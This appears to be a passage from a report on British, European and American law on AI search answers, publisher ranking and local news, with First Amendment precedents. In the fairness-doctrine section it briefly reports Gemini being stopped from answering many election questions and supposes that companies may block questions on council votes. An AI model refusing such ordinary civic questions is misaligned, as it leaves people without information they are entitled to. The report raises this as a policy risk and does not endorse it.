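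Britain is instead banning some kinds of favoritism. Starting December 17, 2026, the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* of June 17 requires Google to rank search results, including those inside AI features, by "objective and non-discriminatory criteria". Google may not consider whether a publisher advertises with it, has a contract with it or has opted out of AI answers. It may still put a local newspaper first because its story is the most relevant, but it doesn't have to.

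Google must give publishers 30 business days' notice of a ranking change they could respond to. If at least 50 publishers tell Google within 30 business days that a change is harming a market, Google must pass the details to the CMA. Few local papers could trigger that referral on their own, but a trade association could organize them.

Some publishers wanted a definition of "objective" that outsiders could verify, but the CMA thought the plain meaning was clear enough (*Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement*, 2026). The Professional Publishers Association told Press Gazette that a six-month exemption for new features gives Google too much room. The exemption is fairly narrow, though. It lets Google treat its own new features differently from rivals' products while testing them, but not favor advertisers or punish publishers that opt out.

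### European and American law

The EU has more laws that affect AI answers, but none imposes duties as specific as Britain's. The Digital Services Act requires Google to assess the risks to media freedom and pluralism before it launches a new search feature. A coalition of media organizations and campaign groups has complained to the German regulator that AI Overviews threaten media diversity. The Act's strictest duties apply only to services that have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has formally designated, so a standalone assistant is exempt until it is designated.

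The European Media Freedom Act, which has applied in full since August 2025, protects news outlets from having their posts arbitrarily removed from very large platforms, but it is much less useful to outlets that an assistant never cites. The AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to publish a summary of the data used to train general-purpose models, but it doesn't require an assistant to say which newspaper an answer came from.

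The Commission also opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025 into Google's use of publishers' work in AI answers. The investigation could eventually bring publishers a right to refuse this use, or payment for it, but Interface notes that complex cases can take up to five years.

No American state appears to require assistants to credit or favor local news. Since January 2026, California has required AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. The NY FAIR News Act, a New York bill introduced in February 2026, would require labels on news written largely by AI. It is aimed at newsrooms, so it would not affect how an assistant chooses its sources.

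### Broadcasters, newspapers and the First Amendment

The U.S. government once imposed public-interest duties on broadcasters. Under the fairness doctrine, adopted in 1949, stations had to cover controversial issues of public importance and present contrasting views. Anyone whose character was attacked during such a discussion could reply on air. In 1964 a Pennsylvania radio station aired an attack on the writer Fred Cook and refused him free time to respond. In *Red Lion v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court upheld the rules. It reasoned that the government could attach conditions to a license because there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one.

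Five years later, the Court rejected a very similar duty for newspapers. Florida law gave political candidates a right to reply to attacks in print, and Pat Tornillo, a candidate for the state legislature, used it to demand space in the Miami Herald. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the justices unanimously struck down the law in an opinion that did not mention *Red Lion*. They acknowledged the argument that a few owners controlled much of the press, but ruled that the government could not tell editors what to publish. They also reasoned that editors might avoid controversy to escape the duty.

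The fairness doctrine went further than any of the current proposals for AI, because it required stations to produce coverage of public issues as well as show it to people. But stations got valuable licenses in return, and AI companies receive nothing comparable. The Federal Communications Commission abandoned the doctrine in 1987, partly because it believed the doctrine led stations to avoid controversial subjects. AI companies could react the same way. In 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering many questions about elections, and a company facing strict duties on local politics might do the same with questions about council votes.

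Prominence rules have a closer precedent in cable television. Congress required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations, and the Supreme Court upheld the rule 5–4 in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1997). The rule applied regardless of a station's views, and cable companies controlled the wire into people's homes. An AI company has less control over what its users can reach, because they can open a newspaper's website in another tab. Google is a little more like a cable company because it dominates search.

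The most relevant recent case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts because those courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority wrote that a platform is expressing itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards, and that a state can't interfere simply to improve the balance of views. By that reasoning, a law telling an assistant to favor certain newspapers would be vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge.

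The reasoning may not extend to AI answers. Developers write guidelines and train their models to prefer some sources, which resembles editing, but nobody at the company chooses what to tell a particular resident about a particular vote. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in *Moody*, asking whether a platform that leaves moderation to an AI model is still making its own expressive choice. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

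American courts would probably uphold some of these duties more readily than others. A right to refuse AI summaries has the best chance, because it limits what a company can take from publishers without dictating what its assistant says. Duties to name sources and to admit when a search found no local reporting mostly require statements of fact. Courts sometimes allow governments to require factual disclosures from businesses, but they disagree about how far this extends beyond advertising. A duty to give prominence to outlets that a government considers trustworthy would be the hardest to defend. The First Amendment would not prevent AI companies from adopting any of these practices voluntarily.
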